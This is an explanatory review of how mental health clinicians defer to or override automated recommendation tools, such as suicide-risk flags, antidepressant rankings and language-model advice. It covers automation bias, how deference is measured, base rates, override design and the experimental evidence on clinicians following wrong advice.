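# Clinician deference to automated recommendations and override design in mental health care

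## What counts as deferring to a tool, and what counts as overriding it?

Mental health clinicians now work with software that estimates a patient's risk of suicide, suggests an antidepressant, sorts referrals or drafts an assessment. A recommendation tool, or "tool", is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis, a triage category or a suggested action for a particular patient. Health services usually leave the final decision with the clinician, so safety depends a good deal on the clinician noticing when the output is wrong. Deference means adopting a tool's output because the tool gave it, without an independent judgement that would support it. An override is a clinician's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. Both are harder to recognise in practice than these definitions suggest, partly because there are few ways in mental health care to find out whether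 the clinician or the tool was right.

### The main kinds of tool

A suicide-risk tool shows the clinician a risk flag when a patient's estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. The US Veterans Health Administration runs a national programme of this kind, REACH VET. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) describes a regression model that uses 61 variables to score every patient once a month. The programme flags the top 0.1%, about 6,000 people, and their clinicians then review their treatment plans.

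Treatment-selection tools show a list of options. PETRUSHKA, from the University of Oxford, ranks antidepressants for the individual patient. The prescriber and patient then discuss the ranking, according to *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. The University of Oxford (2026) reports that the tool improved outcomes over standard treatment in an international randomised trial. The primary outcome was whether patients had stopped the drug by eight weeks (Psychiatric Times, 2026), which does not show how prescribers respond to a bad ranking.

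Referral triage tools offer a category or suggest a level of care. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system and insurer, was evaluating software from the UK company Limbic to help members reach care but had not started using it, according to NPR's *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (2026).

Language models give clinicians finished prose. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* (Ruan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that reads a depressed patient's record, laboratory results and questionnaires and drafts a brief with possible comorbidities, risk factors and treatment options. A clinician may easily miss a recommendation or an omission in such a draft. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) summarises reviews of AI note-taking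 software that found omitted content, misattributed statements and invented details.

Most of the uptake has been in documentation. NPR cites a count of nearly 40 products for transcription and related work, and quotes the psychiatrist John Torous, who sees little clinical use of AI so far. Chatbots that coach or treat patients directly are not recommendation tools unless they also give a clinician something to act on. Kellogg and Sadeh-Sharvit (2022) class such chatbots as engagement technologies in *Pragmatic AI-augmentation in mental healthcare*.

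### One decision, followed through

Marta, an invented patient, is 52 and has depression and hypertensive heart disease. Her psychiatrist, Dr Osei, interviews her and decides on sertraline, then opens the tool, finds venlafaxine ranked first, and prescribes venlafaxine. Under published guidelines, venlafaxine is a less-preferred option for patients with this heart condition. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) used that guidance to build a wrong recommendation for their experiment with prescribers, reported in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*.

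If Osei switched from sertraline only because the tool ranked venlafaxine first, that was deference. It was also a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from a tool. But suppose the ranking had prompted Osei to reread the record and find a letter showing that Marta had twice recovered on venlafaxine with her blood pressure under control. Osei could then justify the same prescription without the tool, and it would no longer be clear that the advice was wrong. If Osei had kept to sertraline, that would have been an override.

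An omission error is a failure to act because the tool did not prompt action. Say the clinic's prescribing software normally warns when a drug clashes with a recorded condition, but Marta's heart disease appears only in a scanned letter that the software cannot read. The software shows no warning and nothing false, but Osei, who would otherwise have asked about her heart, does not ask. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports errors of this kind in an experiment outside mental health. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to show an alert than when they had no decision support.

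Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves relative to other information. An older definition from Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, specifies that people use the automated cue instead of seeking out and processing information themselves. Fluent machine-written text might strengthen this tendency. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

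The bias is a tendency across many decisions, whereas deference happens in a single one. Deference to correct advice causes no error, so it can't be detected by counting errors. It still matters, because a clinician who defers out of habit will also do so when the advice is wrong.

### Why a high agreement rate does not reveal deference

Whether the tool was right and whether the clinician went along with it are separate matters, and together they give four outcomes.

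| | Clinician follows | Clinician departs |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | Good advice accepted | Good advice rejected |
| **Tool wrong** | Commission error, or omission error if the tool was silent | Bad advice rejected |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on human-AI decisions, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Rejecting incorrect advice guarantees a correct decision only when there are two options. A clinician choosing among two dozen antidepressants can reject a bad suggestion and pick something just as bad.

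An agreement rate adds up the left-hand column, so it counts right and wrong recommendations together. Two invented clinicians, Dr Amin and Dr Berg, each see 100 patients with a tool that is right 90 times. Amin judges each case on its merits, follows the tool in 88 of the 90 cases where it is right and overrides it in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong. Berg accepts every recommendation unless the suggested appointment is awkward to arrange, which happens one time in ten whether or not the tool is right. Berg therefore follows 81 of the 90 right recommendations and 9 of the 10 wrong ones. Both clinicians agree with the tool in 90 cases, but Amin makes two commission errors and Berg makes nine.

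Even the full table does not show why anyone agreed, since Amin may have reached the same answer before looking. To account for this, experimenters record each participant's decision before showing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both an agreement fraction and a switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the advice after initially disagreeing with it. Its measure of appropriate reliance leaves out cases of initial agreement because they are not clear evidence of reliance on the system.

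*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that also considers who was right at the start. It separates people who switched to the advice from those who did not, both when the person began right and the advice was wrong and when the person began wrong and the advice was right. Osei's first prescription counts as over-reliance because it replaced a sound choice with a worse one.

When a risk estimate is on a continuous scale, researchers can measure how far the clinician moves toward the tool's estimate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure, called the "weight of advice". If a clinician first estimates a risk at 10%, sees the tool's estimate of 30% and settles on 25%, they have moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75. The weight is informative about deference only when researchers calculate it separately for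 good and bad advice.

None of these measures captures deference exactly. A clinician can switch for a good reason that the tool happened to reveal, as in the second version of Marta's case. And a clinician who reads the output first may never form a view to switch from. A clinic that records only the tool's output and the final choice can calculate little more than an agreement rate.

### Why errors are hard to see in mental health care

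The table is useful only if someone can tell whether the tool was right. No blood test or scan can show this for an antidepressant. A clinician quoted in Psychiatric Times says that research on genetic, imaging and other biomarkers has not found reproducible predictors of response to specific medications. Jacobs and colleagues therefore asked five experienced psychopharmacologists to rate 24 drugs for each invented patient, and treated the most common rating as correct. They also showed participants five options each time, because several are often reasonable.

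The patient's outcome is also weak evidence. Jacobs and colleagues cite figures showing that up to a third of patients do not reach remission after as many as four antidepressants. A patient can do badly on the best available drug or recover on a poor choice. If Marta does badly on venlafaxine, Osei learns little about whether sertraline would have worked.

Much of the evidence also comes from what patients choose to disclose. Many deny suicidal thoughts before they harm themselves, as *Comparing patterns of recent mental health service use for predicting suicidal events* notes, and emergency departments have their own barriers to disclosure. A clinician who overrides a flag after a reassuring interview may be correcting the tool or may be relying on less information than the tool used, and the two cases look the same at the time.

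Suicide is also too rare for individual clinicians to learn from outcomes whether their overrides are sound. Using data from 2018, Harris and colleagues counted an average of 179 suicides a month among about 6.28 million veterans, including 3.4 among the 6,276 who were flagged. Across roughly 150 facilities, that is about 42 flags per site per month and one suicide among a site's flagged patients every three to four years. A correct flag can also look like a false alarm if the patient gets help and survives. Harris and colleagues accept that this could have affected their data, though they expect the effect to be minimal.

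### Base rates and what a flag means

The base rate is how common an outcome is in the group where a service uses the tool. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome. If 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients will attempt suicide in the coming year, the base rate is 2%. If the tool flags half of those 20 and 5% of the other 980, it produces 10 correct flags and 49 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 10 out of 59, or 17%. In a clinic where only 2 patients in 1,000 will make an attempt, the same tool would flag one of them and about 50 others, and the positive predictive value would fall to 2%.

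The tool works as well in the second clinic, where it still flags future attempters at ten times the rate of everyone else, a ratio called the positive likelihood ratio. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found ratios of 6.5 to 9.9. At a ratio of 10, it calculates a one-year positive predictive value of 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeat self-harm in the same hospital group.

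The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of patients. For the same patients identified by the veterans' flag, Harris and colleagues put the positive predictive value at 0.054% for death by suicide within 30 days, and at 5.2% for an attempt or a death.

This complicates any scoring of overrides. In the first invented clinic, a clinician who dismissed all 59 flags unread would be scored as right 49 times, or 83% of the time, despite having ignored ten people who went on to attempt suicide. Patients without a flag are not necessarily safe either, because the other ten attempts come from patients the tool never flagged. A flag on someone who makes no attempt is not necessarily an error, because a flag indicates raised risk, and that person's risk may have been raised.

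### Advising, deciding by default, and prompting an assessment

What counts as following a tool depends on what happens when the clinician does nothing. The term "decision support" often covers three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | If the clinician does nothing | Deference | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool advises | No decision takes effect | Choosing the suggested option because the tool suggested it | Choosing something else |
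| The tool decides unless stopped | The output takes effect | Letting it through unexamined | Stopping or changing it |
| A flag prompts an assessment | No assessment takes place | Letting the flag settle what the assessment finds | Declining to assess |

PETRUSHKA belongs in the first row, because someone still has to write the prescription. A triage system that sent each referral to its suggested waiting list at the end of the day, unless a clinician moved it, would belong in the second row. An overworked clinician could follow that system's suggestion by not getting round to the case, so leaving a referral unmoved would not show that the clinician agreed.

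The distinction between these two rows can disappear in daily work. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions the description of AI systems as advising professionals who then decide, because heavy workloads and time pressure encourage people to accept computer output. A drafted assessment that needs only a signature is formally advice, but it works like a default if the clinician signs without reading it.

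When a flag only recommends an assessment, a clinician who assesses the patient and finds no acute danger has followed the tool. Developers sometimes rely on this assessment. In *AI Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Adult Patients*, Peña-Gómez, Fradera and colleagues (2026), who are building an early-warning system in Catalonia, accepted extra false alarms in order to miss fewer patients, reasoning that clinical evaluation can rule the false alarms out. The best precision (positive predictive value) among their models was 0.58, so at least four flags in ten would be false. If clinicians defer to the flag during the evaluation, the evaluation no longer guards against these false alarms.

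Spittal and colleagues distinguish screening from using the same score to decide who gets a hospital bed or intensive follow-up, and they judge current algorithms too inaccurate for either use. A false flag in screening leads to an unnecessary assessment, but in allocation it can send a scarce treatment to someone who does not need it while a patient below the threshold goes without.

Services can limit any of these arrangements. A scope boundary states the patients, tasks and actions for which clinicians may use a tool. Abstention means that the tool gives no recommendation on a case because its uncertainty is too high. An override trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that takes a case out of the tool's normal path and requires a clinician's own judgement; for Marta it might be any recorded heart disease. An interruptive alert appears over the clinician's work and, unlike a passive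 icon in the record, must be answered or dismissed. Required review is a rule, set by law or by an institution, that a person must examine an automated output before or after it takes effect. Depending on the arrangement, the reviewer must weigh a suggestion against the alternatives, catch a decision before it reaches the patient, or carry out an assessment without letting the flag determine the result.

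## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

In the most direct test in psychiatry, wrong recommendations made prescribers' drug choices worse, while correct ones hardly improved them. In experiments in primary care and general medicine, wrong or contrary advice also changed many doctors' decisions, though the share varied widely with the task and study design. Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented cases or test sets of images, so it doesn't show what happened to patients.

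### Antidepressant recommendations with planted errors

Marta's bad recommendation came from an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, who recruited 220 US clinicians online in August 2019. Of these, 195 were psychiatrists, and the typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years. Each participant chose a drug in 17 written scenarios, five of which came without advice. The other 12 came with recommendations that looked like the output of a machine-learning model, but the researchers had written these themselves so they would know which were wrong. Eight were correct and four were wrong.

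A correct recommendation listed five drugs, starting with one the expert panel considered a best choice. To make a wrong recommendation, the researchers replaced only the first drug with one the panel considered a poor choice, so a clinician who distrusted it could still see four reasonable drugs below. The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, to discourage participants from forming a general view of how accurate the advice was.

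Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug the panel rated best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for one of the worst. The results are average scores, not percentages of correct choices. Without advice, the clinicians averaged 0.357. The table shows their averages with advice, by the kind of explanation that came with it.

| Explanation shown | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
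| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the average score from 0.357 to 0.299, a small but statistically significant drop. Correct recommendations raised it to 0.384, but this gain was not statistically significant. These averages don't measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians followed, but they allow a rough estimate. If misled clinicians scored 0 on choices where they would otherwise have averaged 0.357, wrong advice changed about one choice in six.

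### Why the correct advice did so little good

A clinician who always followed the simulated tool would have scored 0.667, because eight of its 12 recommendations scored 1 and the other four scored 0. Clinicians who saw the recommendations averaged 0.356, almost exactly the same as without them. Their scores rose by 0.027 for each of the eight correct recommendations and fell by 0.058 for each of the four wrong ones, so the total gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

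The researchers chose the tool's error rate, so its lead over the clinicians is not evidence of how well real software performs. The finding is that the clinicians did not benefit from the tool. Even when a best choice was at the top of the screen, they averaged only 0.384 out of a possible 1. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, a tool would have to be right about 68% of the time for the gains to offset the losses, and a tool that was never wrong would raise the average only to 0.384. Clinicians might make more use of a tool they knew to be reliable.

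A similar waste has appeared in general medicine. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as a source of second opinions, summarises a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 gave doctors no statistically significant improvement in reasoning over conventional resources. GPT-4 did well when the researchers tested it alone. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not automatically outperform the model.

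Participants in Jacobs and colleagues' study lost points both by following bad advice and by ignoring good advice. This makes the problem hard to fix by simply telling clinicians to trust a tool less, because a general warning could reduce the first loss while increasing the second.

### Explanations did not protect the prescribers

Designers often hope that an explanation will help a clinician spot a bad recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues tested two kinds of substantive explanation. One listed four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The other gave relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia. They also tested a placebo explanation, which stated only that the recommendations drew on the patient's diagnostic codes, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any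 explanation.

Clinicians scored lowest, averaging 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of patient features. In separate tests of the four wrong-advice scores, only this one was significantly below the unaided score. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that easy-to-read explanations that leave a lot out can make overreliance worse.

The evidence for that suggestion is thin. Each participant saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 0.214 to 0.310 for the feature list and 0.250 to 0.345 for no explanation. These intervals overlap so much that the feature list may have been no worse than giving no explanation. The data do support the more modest conclusion that none of the explanations brought clinicians back up to their unaided score. *AI Consilium* describes a comparable result from Jabbour and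 colleagues, who found that systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Asking these prescribers whether they felt sure of their decisions would have done little to identify the ones the tool had made worse. They rated their confidence at 3.62 out of 5 after wrong advice and 3.67 after no advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rated wrong recommendations only slightly less helpful than correct ones, at 3.40 against 3.52.

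### Familiarity with machine learning

Participants who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were "extremely familiar" with it.

Clinicians who reported more familiarity with machine learning were slightly less accurate. Two thirds of the recommendations were correct, and these clinicians turned down good advice along with the bad. They were also more confident, and they rated the recommendations as more helpful even though they followed fewer of them.

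The 5% figure is also odd because someone picking at random from the 24 drugs the experts rated would match the top recommendation about 4% of the time. It is surprising that experienced prescribers agreed so rarely with a mostly correct list, unless they were avoiding its first suggestion or paying little attention to the task. The contrast between the two groups is a secondary finding based on self-ratings from 40 people at one end of the scale and 45 at the other, which is too weak a basis for a clinic to decide which staff need monitoring.

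### How far the antidepressant result can be trusted

Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media, including a Facebook page for continuing medical education, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Each participant received a $20 gift card. People who answer such an invitation may differ from other prescribers in their interest in technology and in how carefully they complete a survey.

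The standard for a correct answer is also open to question. All five psychopharmacologists on the expert panel came from the northeastern United States. Unaided participants averaged 0.357, below the score for a "fair" choice. Ordinary prescribing may be that poor, or five specialists from one region may share preferences that other competent psychiatrists do not. If the panel's preferences explain the low score, participants had sound reasons to reject some of the advice that seemed correct. This objection applies less to the harm from wrong recommendations, because those recommendations were for drugs the panel had rated at the bottom of the scale.

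Reusing patient descriptions may have weakened the effect of the advice. The researchers wrote only five descriptions and changed the names and ages to create 17 scenarios. A participant who had already chosen a drug for a 35-year-old with insomnia might well choose it again when the same description appeared with another name and age, whatever the tool recommended. The experiment also left out drug combinations and psychotherapy, both of which a psychiatrist would normally consider.

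### Primary care physicians who changed their minds

In the United States, primary care physicians provide much of mental health care, and they have less specialist training with which to judge a tool's advice. Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 420 of them in *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, published in *npj Mental Health Research*. The researchers invited a random sample of 10,000 physicians from a national list, so their participants probably resemble the profession more closely than volunteers from social media do. However, only about one in 25 of those invited were included in the analysis.

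Each physician read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They rated how strongly they agreed that she was a good candidate for a common type of antidepressant or for a formal ADHD assessment. They then read a short or a long description of a fictional AI tool. Finally, they saw the tool's randomly assigned output and made a yes-or-no decision.

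The table gives the share of physicians whose final decision differed from their first assessment. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and odds ratios.

| First assessment | Tool advised against treatment or referral | Tool advised treatment or referral |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | 18% (6 of 33) | 67% (20 of 30) |
| Good candidate | 22% (39 of 181) | 5% (8 of 176) |

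Across both kinds of disagreement, 59 of 211 physicians (28%) changed their decision when the tool contradicted them. Among those whose view matched the tool's, 7% changed their decision anyway. Some of that 7% probably comes from the difference in answer format, since the first question used a five-point scale and the last allowed only yes or no.

The 67% figure comes from only 30 physicians, so it is imprecise. Still, the difference between advice to treat and advice not to treat is large. Ryan and colleagues think fear of liability may explain it, because a doctor who declines a recommended treatment may feel more exposed than one who provides it. The study can't confirm this, partly because the researchers presented the advice to treat as more certain than the advice not to treat, and physicians may have responded to that difference in certainty rather than to the recommended action.

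The researchers did not set a correct answer in this experiment, so neither recommendation was wrong. A physician who switched may have been correcting a poor first impression. The study measures how readily a tool changes physicians' decisions, and the harm would depend on how often it changed them for the worse. For a referral that leads only to an assessment, an unnecessary switch might do little harm.

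Ryan and colleagues also asked the physicians whether they would have decided differently without the tool. Of the 30 who had first judged the patient unsuitable and then saw advice to treat, 20 changed their decision, but only about 8 said that the tool had made the difference. Among physicians who had judged the patient suitable and then saw advice against treatment, 27% said that they would have decided differently without the tool, although only 22% had changed their decision. Self-reports are evidently a poor measure of deference, since they can either understate or overstate it.

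Neither the length of the tool's description nor the choice between the antidepressant and the ADHD referral affected how often physicians switched. Only 3 of the 420 called themselves extremely familiar with AI, compared with 45 of the 220 participants in the antidepressant experiment four years earlier. This gap is another reason to be cautious about the earlier study's familiarity ratings.

### Planted errors in language-model advice

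The results for ranked lists may not apply to language models, which give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of language model advice, run between June and August 2025. The trial included 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished.

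Half of the physicians received the model's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of them. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), called for subtle, clinically significant errors that a trained doctor could still identify. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

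Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). For first-choice diagnosis accuracy, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. Only three of the six recommendations given to the second group contained errors. If those errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for first-choice diagnosis.

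The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The loss combines the harm done by bad advice with the benefit physicians missed by not getting good advice. In the antidepressant experiment, the equivalent gap, between 0.384 and 0.299, is wider than the drop from the unaided score.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial of 72 physicians with AI training. This time, ChatGPT-5.1 gave both groups wrong advice in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The result suggests that clinicians can avoid some of the loss from wrong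 advice, but the trial can't measure the full loss because neither group received error-free advice.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's advice, which apparently included the model's own mistakes. When physicians started with the right answer and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up about 35% of the time (confidence interval roughly 22% to 49%). Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice.

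The model still raised the same physicians' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they started out wrong and the model was right, they adopted the correct answer 64.3% of the time. A model that is right much more often than wrong can improve doctors' average accuracy even if it misleads them in a third of the cases where they could have caught its error. However, the patients it harms are not the ones it helps, and the average does not show which patients were harmed.

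None of these language-model studies is a psychiatric trial, and a limited search found no randomised trial that gave clinicians deliberately wrong language-model advice about psychiatric patients. Van Zyl, writing about the risks of AI for psychologists, also has to rely on evidence about automation bias from medicine. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) returned to antidepressant choice with AI advice in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, but their study is an exploratory pilot. Psychiatrists could follow wrong advice either more often or less often than the clinicians in these studies. They have fewer ways to detect a tool's errors, but may feel freer to disagree with it because their colleagues often disagree with one another.

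### Why the rates differ so much between experiments

The largest effect comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

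Differences in trust may explain part of the gap between these results and those of the antidepressant experiment. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, whereas Jacobs and colleagues attributed every recommendation to a new model. Staff have experience with a tool their clinic uses every day, so the radiology design is more realistic on this point. If trust does explain part of the gap, the antidepressant experiment may understate how often psychiatrists would follow wrong advice from a familiar tool.

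Some of the effect may occur with any advice, whether it comes from software or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered doctors' accuracy under either label. The antidepressant experiment didn't include advice from a colleague for comparison, so it can't show that participants gave the software more weight than they would have given a person.

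### From vignettes to practice

With written cases, researchers can give clinicians wrong advice on purpose, which would be unethical in a clinic. They can randomly assign clinicians to see the same patient with or without the error, so they can be reasonably certain that the wrong advice caused the worse decisions. Records from ordinary practice can rarely show this, because the cases a tool gets wrong are often hard for clinicians too.

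The rates are much less likely to hold in practice. Experimenters plant errors in a third or a half of cases so that they have enough to study, and a tool in use might be wrong far less often. Suppose a service receives 1,000 recommendations a year and its clinicians follow 35% of the wrong ones. If a third of the recommendations are wrong, the clinicians make about 117 commission errors. If 5% are wrong, they make about 18. But clinicians who seldom meet an error may stop looking for one, and if they then followed 70% of the wrong recommendations, they would make 35 commission errors. A vignette study with frequent errors can't show how attentive clinicians will be when errors are rare.

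Clinicians reading a vignette also receive all the facts they will get, without having to ask for them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence on language models comes from fixed text or structured tasks, not from consultations that unfold as the doctor asks questions. In psychiatry, much of the work is deciding what to ask. A study using fixed text can't show whether Dr Osei would discover Marta's heart condition in conversation and reject the tool's suggestion, or read the suggestion first and never raise the subject.

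The experiment also ends when the clinician makes a decision. In a clinic, a pharmacist might query the prescription, Marta might refuse it, or Osei might change it at the next appointment. These checks would prevent some of the harm that a vignette score seems to imply. But interruptions, full waiting rooms and tired staff could make errors harder to catch.

The better outcomes in the PETRUSHKA trial give some reason to think that good advice helps more in practice than Jacobs and colleagues found. However, National Health Executive's *Major trial finds that AI tool could transform antidepressant prescribing* reports that the tool also considers the patient's preferences and concerns about side effects, so the benefit may have come from the recommendations or from the conversations that accompanied them.

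These vignette experiments also concentrate on advice that clinicians can see and do not measure omission errors, which is a serious gap for suicide-risk tools. In the 2018 veterans' data, about 98% of suicides were among patients the model had not flagged, and no experiment described here can show whether the lack of a flag reassured their clinicians.

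## Why do clinicians defer, and why do they sometimes refuse good advice?

Researchers usually attribute deference to the effort of checking, divided attention, time pressure, trust in the tool and fear of blame. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from aviation, pathology and other fields outside mental health. The few experiments on mental health clinicians also suggest that they tend to discount advice that contradicts them. Psychiatrists rated correct advice lower when they believed that software had produced it.

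### The effort of checking

Dr Osei can accept the recommendation of venlafaxine with one click, but checking it would mean finding Marta's scanned letter, comparing it with the guideline and perhaps asking her more questions. Suppose each check takes five minutes and the tool is wrong in 5% of cases. Then 19 of every 20 checks would change nothing, and Osei would spend an average of 100 minutes checking for every error found. A busy clinician could easily stop checking without deciding that the tool deserves trust.

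*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes a pilot experiment in which most participants were nurses. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones on average, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper suggests they may have done so because it saved effort, or because the advice seemed plausible or was hard to verify. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, a few participants had seen colleagues click and move on because verifying the result took longer.

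Neither study tested mental health clinicians. Checking a recommendation may take them more effort, because a radiologist can look at the image again, while a psychiatrist may need to see the patient again or call a relative.

### Divided attention and time pressure

The idea that busy people overlook automation errors comes from aviation, where researchers first described automation bias. Someone doing several things at once has less attention for monitoring the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that most human-factors research links the bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs when people have only one task. The difficulty of verifying the output may therefore be a separate cause. Romeo and Conti (2025) note that earlier reviews of automation bias covered traditional computer aids, not AI systems.

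Van Zyl applies cognitive load theory to psychologists, who may have to follow a client's account while watching a screen and responding to prompts. Van Zyl argues that this could overload working memory and push them towards quicker, shallower reasoning, but offers no experiment on psychologists to support the argument.

Time pressure is easier to test. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this first without help, then two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model that was accurate on about half of the images. In each round, they judged half of the images with a ten-second countdown.

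The countdown did not make participants give up correct answers more often. With or without it, 19 of 280 aided estimates (7%) moved from the correct side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also lay. But the resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4 without it. Participants also moved further towards the AI's estimates in general, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

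The 7% can't be compared directly with the 35% of correct answers that physicians gave up in the language-model study described earlier, because the two figures have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant had started out wrong. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the changes may also have been ordinary inconsistency.

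Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. In their statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the final answer and the participant's own earlier estimate 0.55. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.48 and 0.50. Averaging one's own view with a good independent estimate is sensible, so these weights do not by themselves show a mistake. More worryingly, participants still moved towards the AI's estimate, though less so, when it was further from the truth than their own.

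Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown on a single image poorly reproduces the time pressure of an overbooked clinic. Results from earlier studies of time pressure are also mixed, with some showing more reliance on automation and others less. It is too early to assume that longer appointments would reduce deference in psychiatry, though they would at least give clinicians time to check recommendations.

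### Trust in the tool and confidence in oneself

In research on human-machine systems, Lee and Moray (1992) described how people tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. An unsure trainee could therefore follow a recommendation that a confident consultant would overrule, even if both trusted the tool equally.

The pathology experiment modestly supports this. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale for each point on a five-point confidence rating, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Greater confidence in the aided estimate was associated with more reliance, by 0.08 per point. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by AI support align with it more, but matching the AI's answer may instead make people more confident.

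Some evidence also comes from mental health diagnosis. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision-support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence was higher with the system, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058). Confidence was not related to whether the system was right. If a tool raises confidence regardless of its accuracy, clinicians lose a signal that might prompt them to look again.

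### Fear of blame

A clinician who privately disagrees with a risk flag may still find it safer to follow, because the flag stays in the record. If the clinician sends a flagged patient home and the patient then attempts suicide, anyone reviewing the case can see the warning. An unnecessary admission harms the patient in less visible ways and may never lead to an inquiry.

*Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice* (Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues, 2022) describes ten focus groups with 40 staff at a Boston hospital, 24 of them from psychiatry. Liability came up in every group and was the most common concern. Many participants feared being held legally responsible if they chose not to hospitalise a patient whom the model had classed as high risk. In six groups, participants expected more patients to need emergency evaluations or inpatient beds.

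The participants were describing their expectations of a tool they did not yet use, so the study can't show that fear of blame changes decisions. Ryan and colleagues suspected the same motive in primary care physicians but could not isolate it either.

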